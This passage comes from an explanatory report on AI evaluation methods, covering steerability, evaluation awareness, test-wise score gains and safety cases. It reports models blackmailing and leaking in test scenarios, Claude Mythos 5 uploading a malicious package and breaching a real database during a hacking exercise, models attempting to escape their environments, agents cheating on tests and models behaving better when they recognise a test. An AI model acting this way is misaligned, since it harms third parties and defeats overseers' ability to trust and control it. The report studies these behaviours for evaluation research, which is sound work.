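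If the same kind of search produces the opposite behaviour just as easily, the result shows steerability, which is how far prompts can move a model in either direction. It is little evidence of how the model behaves without such prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured the two separately. They used prompts to push models along each trait's scale in steps from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the push and the measured tendency was at least 0.9. The models still differed in their starting tendencies, and some resisted the prompts. Llama 3.2, for example, stayed on the cautious side of a scale for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, even when the prompt pushed it the other way.

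*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares models' responses under two opposed prompts, one favouring government power and one favouring individual rights. Gemma 3 27B's responses differed greatly between the two prompts in English, Romanian and Chinese. The prompts changed Claude Sonnet 4's responses less in some languages than in others, so a model's resistance to prompts may hold only under certain conditions.

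Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 opposite goals in the leaking scenario. The model leaked in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 60% when its goal was to share benefits globally and the company disagreed. It was willing to betray the company for either assigned goal, so the experiment hadn't uncovered patriotism. That willingness had limits, since the model leaked in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

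*From 8B to Frontier*, a rerun on 22 models, makes it possible to compare steerability on blackmail itself. It ran each version 100 times.

| Model | Told not to endanger people | Told that a compliance team will review its actions | Original prompt | Told that nobody will review them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The two models look almost the same under the original prompt. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 86 points for GPT-4.1 and only 25 for DeepSeek V3.2, so DeepSeek's behaviour is a much better candidate for a stable disposition, at least within this scenario.

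Steerability can still be dangerous in itself. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found that optimised prompts raised the measured harmfulness of every model they tested. A claim about what determined attackers can get out of a model does not depend on whether the opposite prompt would have made the model kinder.

The weight w(c) in the formula above is how often a situation occurs in use, and nobody knows it for the blackmail scenario. Suppose one office task in ten million resembled the scenario. At a blackmail rate of 96%, a billion tasks would then include about 96 cases of blackmail, which is rare but would still harm the people blackmailed.

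Zero cases in 100 control runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a model blackmailed someone in 0.1% of ordinary tasks that revealed a secret, 100 runs would include no cases about 90% of the time. Ordinary situations have the largest weights, so they need far more runs than contrived ones, but they usually get fewer.

Evaluators also need to test different harms separately. In the rerun, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs. A low rate in one scenario may mean only that the model is too weak to carry out that plan.

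### Good behaviour in a model that recognises the test

The newest models in the rerun (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs under every instruction, including one that declared all strategies acceptable. *From 8B to Frontier* suggests that these models have learned a principle. That may be true, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs and described how the scenario was set up to manipulate it.

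Recognition of this kind, known as evaluation awareness, is the most important mask in behaviour testing. It may arise here because Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, and models trained since then could have been trained on descriptions of it. Training on close copies of the test is a less likely explanation for the Opus models, since Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic did this with only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A model that recognises a test might also have behaved well without recognising it. Checking this would require testing the same models in situations that they don't recognise.

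It is hard to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other conversations is different from recognising that one is being tested, much as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't detect where its own computer is.

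In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) avoid this problem by examining the reasoning a model writes as it answers. They chose 55 harmful requests that often led Qwen3-32B to mention testing, and collected 500 of its replies to each. Another model then sorted the replies by what kind of test, if any, the reasoning mentioned.

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of replies | Refused |
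|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model is willing to do | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

A model mostly follows instructions, even harmful ones, when it interprets the situation as a test of its ability to follow them, but it usually refuses when it interprets the situation as a test of its limits.

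Some of this difference may come from the requests, because a blatantly harmful one could prompt both suspicion and refusal. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap between the two kinds of awareness from 37 points to about 25. To test for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences such as "The user is testing my ability to refuse" into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. The insertions clearly changed the model's behaviour, with the largest gap, 22 points, between one ability sentence and one safety sentence. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its discussion, the ability sentences led to fewer refusals, as expected, but according to its results paragraph, they led to less compliance. The most likely explanation is a swapped label, but until the paper is corrected, the table is better evidence than the insertions.

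The distinction affects a method that developers already use. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 describe tests in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to suppress evaluation awareness. The size of the reduction is not enough to interpret such a test. Suppose that a model mentions a test in 30 of 100 replies and the adjustment removes 10 of these mentions. Using the refusal rates in the table, and assuming that awareness causes the whole difference, refusals would fall by

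10 × (42.6% − 34.7%) ≈ 0.8

if all ten concerned ability, and by

10 × (79.8% − 34.7%) ≈ 4.5

if all ten concerned safety. Both adjustments would count as a one-third reduction in awareness, but the second would uncover more than five times as much hidden compliance.

Zhuang and Aranguri ran most of their experiments on one model and one set of requests, so the percentages may not carry over to other models or requests. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, and counting mentions would then miss cases where this recognition hides its usual behaviour.

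### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In the blackmail experiment, models faced a fictional situation that they might have thought was real. The reverse happened in 2026, when evaluators told several Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic published its assessment of the resulting incidents in September 2026.

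All four incidents took place during hacking exercises. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside machines ran it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, its reasoning described the internet as simulated.

If the model sincerely believed it was attacking a practice target, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats real ones, since its job was to attack practice targets. Anthropic gave roughly that explanation in its first report, in July. By September the company had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

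Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

The researchers also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the share of continuations that admitted the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. If serious doubt that the world was fake made no difference, believing it was fake can't have been the whole trigger. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of continuations.

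The model seems to have continued partly because of momentum. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 did similar damage for a different reason. It had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, it called the website real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Extra evidence that the business was real barely changed its rate of interference (69% before, 67% after). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interference was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. This model interfered because it appeared to have permission, and a test that varied only how realistic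 the setting looked would have missed that.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which this time was true. Their rates are hard to interpret because the models may have repeated the biased reasoning from the real incidents, or they may have correctly inferred from clues in the simulation that it was fake.

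Believing that a scenario is a test seems to have opposite effects in the two cases. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it said it was in an evaluation, whereas the hacking models did harm when they said the world was simulated. Zhuang and Aranguri's distinction between tests of character, where the right answer is to refuse, and tests of skill, where it is to succeed, may explain the difference. The blackmail scenario looks like a test of character, and a hacking exercise looks like a test of skill. The parallel is imperfect, because Qwen refused slightly more often when it suspected a test of skill than when it suspected nothing. Still, evaluators can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

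It is unclear how often any of this would happen outside a test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but most of those runs never put a model in a comparable position. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't asked to carry out a cyberattack, but its follow-up tests make this slightly less reassuring for Mythos 5. In those tests, models were given ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish within their permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

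Those rates have the same weakness as the blackmail results, because the program running the tests was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic has made the new scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes find reasons to disregard the evidence, though significantly less often than older models.

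## Which checks can tell the two kinds of gain apart?

METR's 2024 guidelines are the most detailed written procedure for deciding which gains to keep. An evaluator uses one set of tasks, the development set, to improve the prompts, tools and training, then takes the final score from a separate test set. The score is meant to reflect what a moderately determined outsider could get from the model, without requiring the evaluator to do all of the outsider's work.

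### Sorting the failures

The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause, because the cause determines what they may correct in the final test.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
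| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model uses one tool too often | Fix it, or decide to patch it everywhere | Patch it if that was the decision, otherwise leave it |

The evaluator continues until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all other major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important.

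METR's signs of a spurious failure are that an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, and that the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a little training could correct, whereas one that errs in both directions has a problem with judgement. Missing knowledge is spurious only if the same few facts would help on tasks in general, as today's date might. Lacking a hint that helps with one task is a real failure. This rule also works well for optimised prompts, where it would exclude the footballers' birth dates that GEPA put into one of its prompts.

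Elicitation gains and test-wise gains are hardest to separate when a fix involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent's browsing tool doesn't display part of a web page that one task requires. This looks like a bug, and METR normally treats bugs as spurious failures. But the fix may be a few lines of code for that one page, which would raise the score without making the agent any better at using other pages. METR therefore tells evaluators to treat such a case as underperformance by the agent. However, an attacker who needed that page could write the same few lines, so the gain would be genuine for a claim about that attacker.

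The guidelines let evaluators choose how to handle trade-offs, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 test tasks and fails 15 others because of trade-offs. One evaluator patches all 15 failures and reports a score of 65. Another fixes the problems only on the development set, finds that the fixes carry over to five of the 15 test tasks, and reports 55. Both followed the procedure, provided they chose their approach before seeing the test results.

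### Signs of overfitting

METR lists several warning signs to look for after the final run. The most useful is a development score well above the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. The evaluator should then try an agent tuned less closely to the development tasks, to see whether the tuning is lowering the test score. But comparing the two scores won't reveal a loophole that both sets share. Success on very hard tasks, or scores that vary widely on a single task (such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10), may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass.

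The guidelines are also stricter about discounting successes than about excusing failures. An evaluator may alter and rerun a task that seems too easy only if it has a clear bug or if new human attempts show that it has become much easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution. METR worries that a developer could otherwise dismiss inconvenient successes. This precaution is sensible in a test for danger, but it means that gains that may be test-wise are counted as genuine when the evidence is unclear.

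When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or tested the three categories experimentally. METR's accompanying *autonomy evals guide* warns that misclassified failures can make the final score too high or too low.

### What later guidance changed

Later procedures have kept the separate sets of tasks and added better record-keeping. When METR measures time horizons, it still fixes spurious failures on development tasks before the final runs. The UK AI Security Institute's checklist includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into the tuning. Its researchers also report changes that didn't work, which helps readers judge how many attempts preceded a success.

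The newest procedure comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing a test into three parts with no questions in common:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning
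- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

Evaluators should record every change, the reason for it and its effect. NAAIMES considers tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme separate from Jo and Wilson's card of the same name, would help readers spot this mistake by asking evaluators to explain how they divided the data. It also asks how they controlled for the effects of instructions and prompt format.

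The network's guidance builds on a draft from the US government. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 2026. NAAIMES tells evaluators to categorise failures systematically but doesn't say which ones they may correct. Its guidance also leaves out agent tests, behaviour tests and the interpretation of results, and for agents it refers readers to METR's protocol, among other sources. METR's categories of failure, though untested, therefore remain the most specific advice on which corrections to accept.

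### Two prompts and two formats

A more direct check is whether a gain persists when the test format changes. For example, an evaluator could run the original and optimised prompts on a multiple-choice test, then on the same questions without answer options.

| | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Free response | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Ten of the 20 points survive. The other ten are the difference between the two gains:

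(65 − 45) − (40 − 30) = 10.

These scores fit the earlier example if the optimised prompt both recovers the ten lost answers and includes a hint to pick the longest option when unsure. The hint doesn't help when there are no options, so the free-response gain comes only from recovered answers.

The subtraction splits the gain correctly only if both versions cover the same content, the marking is equally accurate for both, and the prompt makes sense in both formats. An instruction to answer with a single letter, for example, would ruin the free responses.

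A recovered answer must also be worth the same number of points in each format. That holds here because the model scored nothing on the ten questions before, when it refused them or gave unreadable answers. If it had instead been guessing among four options, it would already have got about 2.5 of them right. Recovering all ten would then add only 7.5 points to the multiple-choice score, and the other 12.5 of the 20 points would come from something else.

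A harder format can hide a real gain. Suppose the optimised prompt contains no hint about length but stops the model from refusing 20 questions that it can answer correctly when it sees the options. If the model can answer only half of those questions without the options, its free-response score will rise by only ten points. The gains would be the same as in the table, although none of the multiple-choice gain came from exploiting the test. If the model gets almost every answer wrong in the new format, the test may show no gain at all.

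An evaluator can estimate this effect using a gain they know is real. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that it recovers hidden abilities, and such a model could also be used to compare formats. If giving the password raises the multiple-choice score by 20 points and the free-response score by only 12, a real gain shrinks to 60% of its size in the harder format. The ten surviving points then correspond to 10 / 0.6 ≈ 17 points of the original gain. This assumes that the optimised prompt recovers the same sort of knowledge as the password does.

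Survival isn't proof of elicitation either, since the optimised prompt may also suit the quirks of whatever grader marks the free responses.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

The comparison uses four scores, each with its own chance error. If each comes from a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of the ten-point difference is

√[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 200] ≈ 0.068,

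or nearly 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the test-wise part could be zero or could be the entire gain. With 1,000 questions per score, the interval narrows to about 4 to 16. Using the same questions throughout usually helps, because differences in their difficulty then largely cancel out.

This is a practical problem because final sets are often small. Dividing a 200-question test as NAAIMES suggests leaves only 40 to 60 questions for the final score. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

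Many researchers don't report how uncertain their comparisons are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, with 29 experts reading papers from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

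The review covers papers up to 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, so it doesn't show how safety institutes report their own tests. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement matters less for the 16% figure than for vaguer questions, such as whether a definition is contested.

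### New questions, new wording and placebo prompts

Held-out items are the simplest protection against choosing a prompt that works only on the questions used to tune it or that scored well by luck. They can't be used to detect a cue that runs through the whole test, such as correct options that tend to be longer than the wrong ones.

Questions from another source are therefore better than a random slice of the same test. When METR measured how much its elicitation had improved its agents, it used a mixture of new tasks rather than the ones it had worked on while building the scaffold. METR still warns that it may have matched the difficulty of those tasks too closely to the best agents of the time, which would exaggerate the gain. An outside body can also keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a US government programme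 that scores models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text.

Rewording the questions tests whether a gain depends on particular phrases. Bean and colleagues recommend asking language models the same thing in several ways, which exams for people rarely do, because small changes to a question can affect a model's answer. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically.

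Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal more. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems wouldn't predict success with larger numbers, where language models struggle. But larger numbers also make a problem harder, so the evaluator should run both prompts on both versions and compare the gains, as in the example with two formats.

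Rewording leaves many cues in place, including the relative length of the options. Running the choices-only test with both prompts can help here. If the optimised prompt raises the score even when the questions are hidden, it probably helps the model make better use of the options.

The answer format can also be an obstacle. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answers, such as a data file with named fields, which are difficult for some models to produce. The reviewers suggest testing that skill separately and allowing retries.

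A placebo prompt controls for the effect of adding text. It is as long as the optimised prompt and similar in style, but gives no advice about the task or the test. This check is useful because small differences in wording can change scores a great deal, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Neither METR's guidelines nor the network's include it.

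Suppose the original prompt scores 45, several placebos average 51 and the optimised prompt scores 65. About six of the 20 points gained then come from having a longer prompt of any kind, and 14 from the optimised prompt's content. Using several placebos matters because a single one may score unusually high or low. Irrelevant text can also lower scores, as the trivia about honey and the Nile did for GPT-5 mini in mathematics.

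A placebo prompt can't show whether the remaining 14 points are genuine, because "answer every question" and "pick the longest option" would both score higher than the placebo. To separate their effects, the evaluator can delete the prompt's instructions one at a time and rescore. If deleting the line about long options removes most of the gain, that line was its main source. Some instructions work only in combination, though, so the losses from deleting single lines may not add up to the total gain.

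### A second test of the same ability

Koretz used a second test to check whether pupils' gains on a state exam were real, and the same method works for models. If a prompt has brought out knowledge of virology, the model should also do better on another virology test. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that tests of different things agree less.

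Genuine gains can also appear across unrelated subjects, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. For example, a prompt that stops refusals or formatting errors might raise scores on virology, law and history.

The method needs a second test that measures the same thing, and for many safety concepts it isn't clear that one exists. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then checked how similarly the remaining 48 ranked the models.

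Capability tests agreed with one another fairly consistently, but safety tests often didn't, even when they were designed for the same purpose. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of tests ranked the models in nearly unrelated orders, and some in roughly opposite ones. A prompt that makes a model look less biased on one test may therefore have no effect on another, even if the first gain is real.

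Among the capability tests, those of reasoning agreed with those of knowledge about as closely as with each other, so a gain on both is poor evidence of which ability improved. Several groups of safety tests, including those on ethics and privacy, tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another.

The BBQ test of social bias shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible agreement. So telling a model to reason step by step could improve its BBQ score without making it any less biased. This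 matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, as Desai and colleagues found.

Tests can also agree because they share a format. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether an AI model marked the test, sharing a format predicted agreement even more strongly, and measuring the same concept no longer helped predict it. An evaluator checking a multiple-choice gain should therefore choose a second test with a different format, or both tests may reward the same trick.

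Refusal tests and over-refusal tests were the clearest success. Refusal tests reward a model for declining harmful requests, while over-refusal tests penalise it for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Running both is a useful check on any prompt meant to make a model safer. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, the prompt has made the model more cautious without making it better at telling the two apart.

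Weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety test is bad. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't vary together, and that test creators often define their concepts too loosely to tell whether this is the case. The study also didn't adjust for general ability, which affects scores on many tests at once. According to Kearns's thesis, statistical methods that extract underlying abilities from many scores have a related problem, because the main "ability" they find is often little more than the size of the model.

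This is less of a problem for judging a prompt, because the evaluator compares a model with itself, so a gain on two tests can't be due to model size. But Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of different models and didn't study gains from elicitation. The same prompt could still affect scores differently on two tests that rank models similarly, so the evaluator has to measure the gain on both.

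### Reading how the model got there

Transcripts can reveal behavior that score comparisons can't, such as an agent copying a published solution, but it is hard to choose which ones to read. METR's guidelines require someone to read every test run that got less than the best possible score, and NAAIMES recommends concentrating on failed runs and odd outputs. Reading failures is the right way to find obstacles that elicitation has missed. But test-wise gains produce successes, so an agent that gets a perfect score by cheating could escape both kinds of review.

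To find out why a score rose, the evaluator should start with tasks that the model failed under the old set-up and passed under the new one. If the transcripts show that the model used to refuse and now answers, or that its correct answers used to be unreadable, the gain is probably genuine. If the model now writes that it can't tell which option is right but picks C because it is the longest, the gain is test-wise.

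Random samples easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 61% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to help search the transcripts, and NAAIMES adds that people should check a representative sample of the tool's verdicts.

Transcripts are better evidence of what an agent did than of why a model chose an answer, since a model can choose an option because of its length without that appearing in the transcript.

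### Looking at individual questions

The pattern of gains and losses across questions can expose a cue that is never mentioned in the model's output. In the 60 questions on which the invented model guesses, the longest option is correct on about 25 and wrong on the other 35.

| | Right by blind guessing | Right with the longest-option hint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option correct (25 questions) | About 6 | 25 | +19 |
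| Longest option wrong (35 questions) | About 9 | 0 | −9 |

The net gain is only ten because 19 answers became right and nine became wrong. A prompt that fixes refusals could produce the same net gain without making any right answers wrong. Some answers change by chance, so the evaluator should first run the original prompt twice to see how many do.

This check needs only one model and two prompts, but the evaluator has to suspect a particular cue to sort the questions by it. It also can't settle every case, because a question with a cue may still test knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

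With results from many models, researchers can look for faulty questions without guessing the fault in advance. They calculate each question's discrimination, which is the correlation between answering it correctly and the score on the rest of the test. On a good question this correlation is clearly positive, because models that do well on the other questions tend to get it right. A value near zero or below suggests a wrong answer key, an ambiguity or a cue.

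Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, measured the discrimination of 567 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, while on two others the models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. MMLU-Pro had far fewer poor questions, though some remained after expert review. High discrimination doesn't guarantee a good question, because a question can also have high discrimination if strong models are better at exploiting a cue in it.

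Grouping questions by which models get them right can reveal that a whole test partly measures something other than the intended skill. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups that largely followed which animal was the right answer. Some models apparently tended to name particular animals, perhaps because it seems natural to be afraid of a wolf, so the scores partly reflected that tendency. A prompt that changed the tendency could raise the score without improving deduction.

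Questions can also overlap so much that a test contains less information than its length suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Results on some questions rose and fell together even after they allowed for general ability and ability on each benchmark. Standard errors that treat every question as independent will then be too small. Information about who submitted a model also accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did, but Hardy and colleagues caution against treating this as an effect of the submitters.

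All of these analyses need models' answers to individual questions, which many developers don't publish. Jiang and colleagues have collected more than eight million such results from 64 datasets. Some researchers want to restrict access to test questions because models may be trained on them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy makes such contamination harder for outsiders to detect. Questions that test weapons knowledge may also be sensitive, so an evaluator might share which ones a model got right or wrong without sharing the text.

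### Where to start when time is short

According to the network's guidance, it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform and what results would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

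For an optimised prompt, a reasonable order would be:

1. **Set questions aside.** Before tuning, write down what the score should show and reserve the final questions. This costs almost nothing, but nobody can do it properly afterwards.
2. **Read the prompt.** Look for advice about answer options or the grader, and for facts that help with only one question. Delete those lines and rescore on the tuning questions.
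3. **Score the reserved questions.** Run the original prompt, the optimised prompt and a few placebos, and calculate the uncertainty. If the gain has gone, the remaining checks are unnecessary.
4. **Examine the answers that changed.** Count losses as well as gains, sort them by any likely cue, and read the transcripts of the new successes.
5. **Change the format.** Rewriting questions and marking free responses takes much more work, so leave this until the cheaper checks have failed to explain the gain.
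6. **Use a second test.** This gives the broadest evidence but costs the most, particularly if no suitable test exists.

In agent tests, the order of checks should be different. The evaluator should read the new successes before calculating the gain, because one loophole can account for many of them and more runs will only make the wrong score more precise. The evaluator should then close any loophole found and rerun the affected tasks, since an agent that looked up an answer may also have been able to work it out.

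## What may a developer or regulator conclude from an elicited score?

Once an evaluator knows roughly where a gain came from, a developer or regulator still has to decide what to conclude from the score. They usually want to make one of four claims about a dangerous task, and each claim is prone to a different mistake.

| Claim | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | The evaluator elicited too little, and an ability stayed hidden |
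| The model can do it | The successes were test-wise |
| The model will not do it | The model behaved well only because it recognised the test or had practised similar cases |
| The model might do it | The prompt supplied the behaviour, or nobody says how likely "might" is |

The claim that a model "might" misbehave is the weakest, and a single genuine case is enough to establish it. It is also easy to abuse, because it applies equally to a model that misbehaves once in ten runs and one that misbehaves once in ten million, which call for very different precautions.

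A test-wise gain ruins the evidence for "can" but does no harm to "cannot", and may even strengthen it. Suppose a model scores 48% on a four-option test with the longest-option hint, which makes its guesses right 42% of the time. If it gets credit for every answer it knows, then

0.48 = m + (1 − m) × 0.42,

so m, the share of answers it knows, is about 10%. An evaluator who assumed blind guessing would have estimated 31%. A low score in spite of the hint is therefore stronger evidence of ignorance than the same score without it.

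This only works if the elicitation was good. If refusals and formatting faults cost the model half of the answers it knows, a model that knows 75% of them would get the same score:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.48.

The risks are reversed for a claim that a model "will not" behave badly, because a high score on a behaviour test means good behaviour. A test-wise gain therefore makes the model look safer than it is. For example, when Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases close to its test, results on separate audits didn't improve. Elicitation helps by searching for bad behaviour. If a determined search of realistic situations finds none, the claim becomes more credible, but only for situations like those searched.

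### Elicitation as a premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could build one against scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

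A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, or that control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on the claim that the model won't scheme.

The two arguments from inability require "sufficient elicitation", meaning that testers have brought out performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to it. If weak elicitation makes the first factor too low, the risk calculated by multiplying the factors will be too low by the same proportion. For example, with invented figures of 1%, 10% and 10%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If the first factor is really 50%, the risk is 1 in 200.

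To meet the premise, they recommended state-of-the-art scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible. But fine-tuning can hide an ability. In their example, a model is better at solving physics problems by simulation than by deriving exact solutions. If all the training examples use derivations, the model will switch to its weaker method, and its score will understate what it can do.

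Barnett and Thiergart (2024) were more sceptical in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argued that a demonstrated capability is only a lower bound, since nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer who had concluded from the first result that the model could not exploit such flaws would have been wrong.

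However, a success gives a lower bound on capability only if the model actually did the task. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability, though they warn that success on a test may not carry over to real tasks. Their claim is too strong, because an agent that copied a published repair has shown only that it can find and copy repairs.

Their companion paper proposed a rule for regulators. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, wanted developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. Three of these concern existing models:

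- The evaluators considered every relevant threat.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones.
- The elicitation was adequate.

They argued that development should stop if the developer can't justify its assumptions. They also conceded that many of the assumptions couldn't be justified at the time, so a strict regulator would have had to halt a lot of work. That will seem excessive to people who think the risks were still small in 2024, but perhaps not to those who think a single missed capability could be catastrophic.

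The second assumption, that a model able to do the real task would also pass the test, supports only claims that a model cannot do the task. A claim that a model can do it requires the converse, that a model which passes the test would also succeed at the real task. Test-wise gains violate this converse assumption. A developer should state which of the two assumptions its claim depends on.

### Inability arguments in 2026

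Balesni and colleagues expected arguments from inability to become harder to make as models improved, and by 2026 they had. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Doing so by testing alone would have required more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as poor choices of what to measure in an open-ended research task, and partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

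When a model passes nearly every task in a test, better elicitation can't support a claim about what the model cannot do, because the tasks are too easy to show its limits. The evaluator has to use harder tasks or other kinds of evidence.

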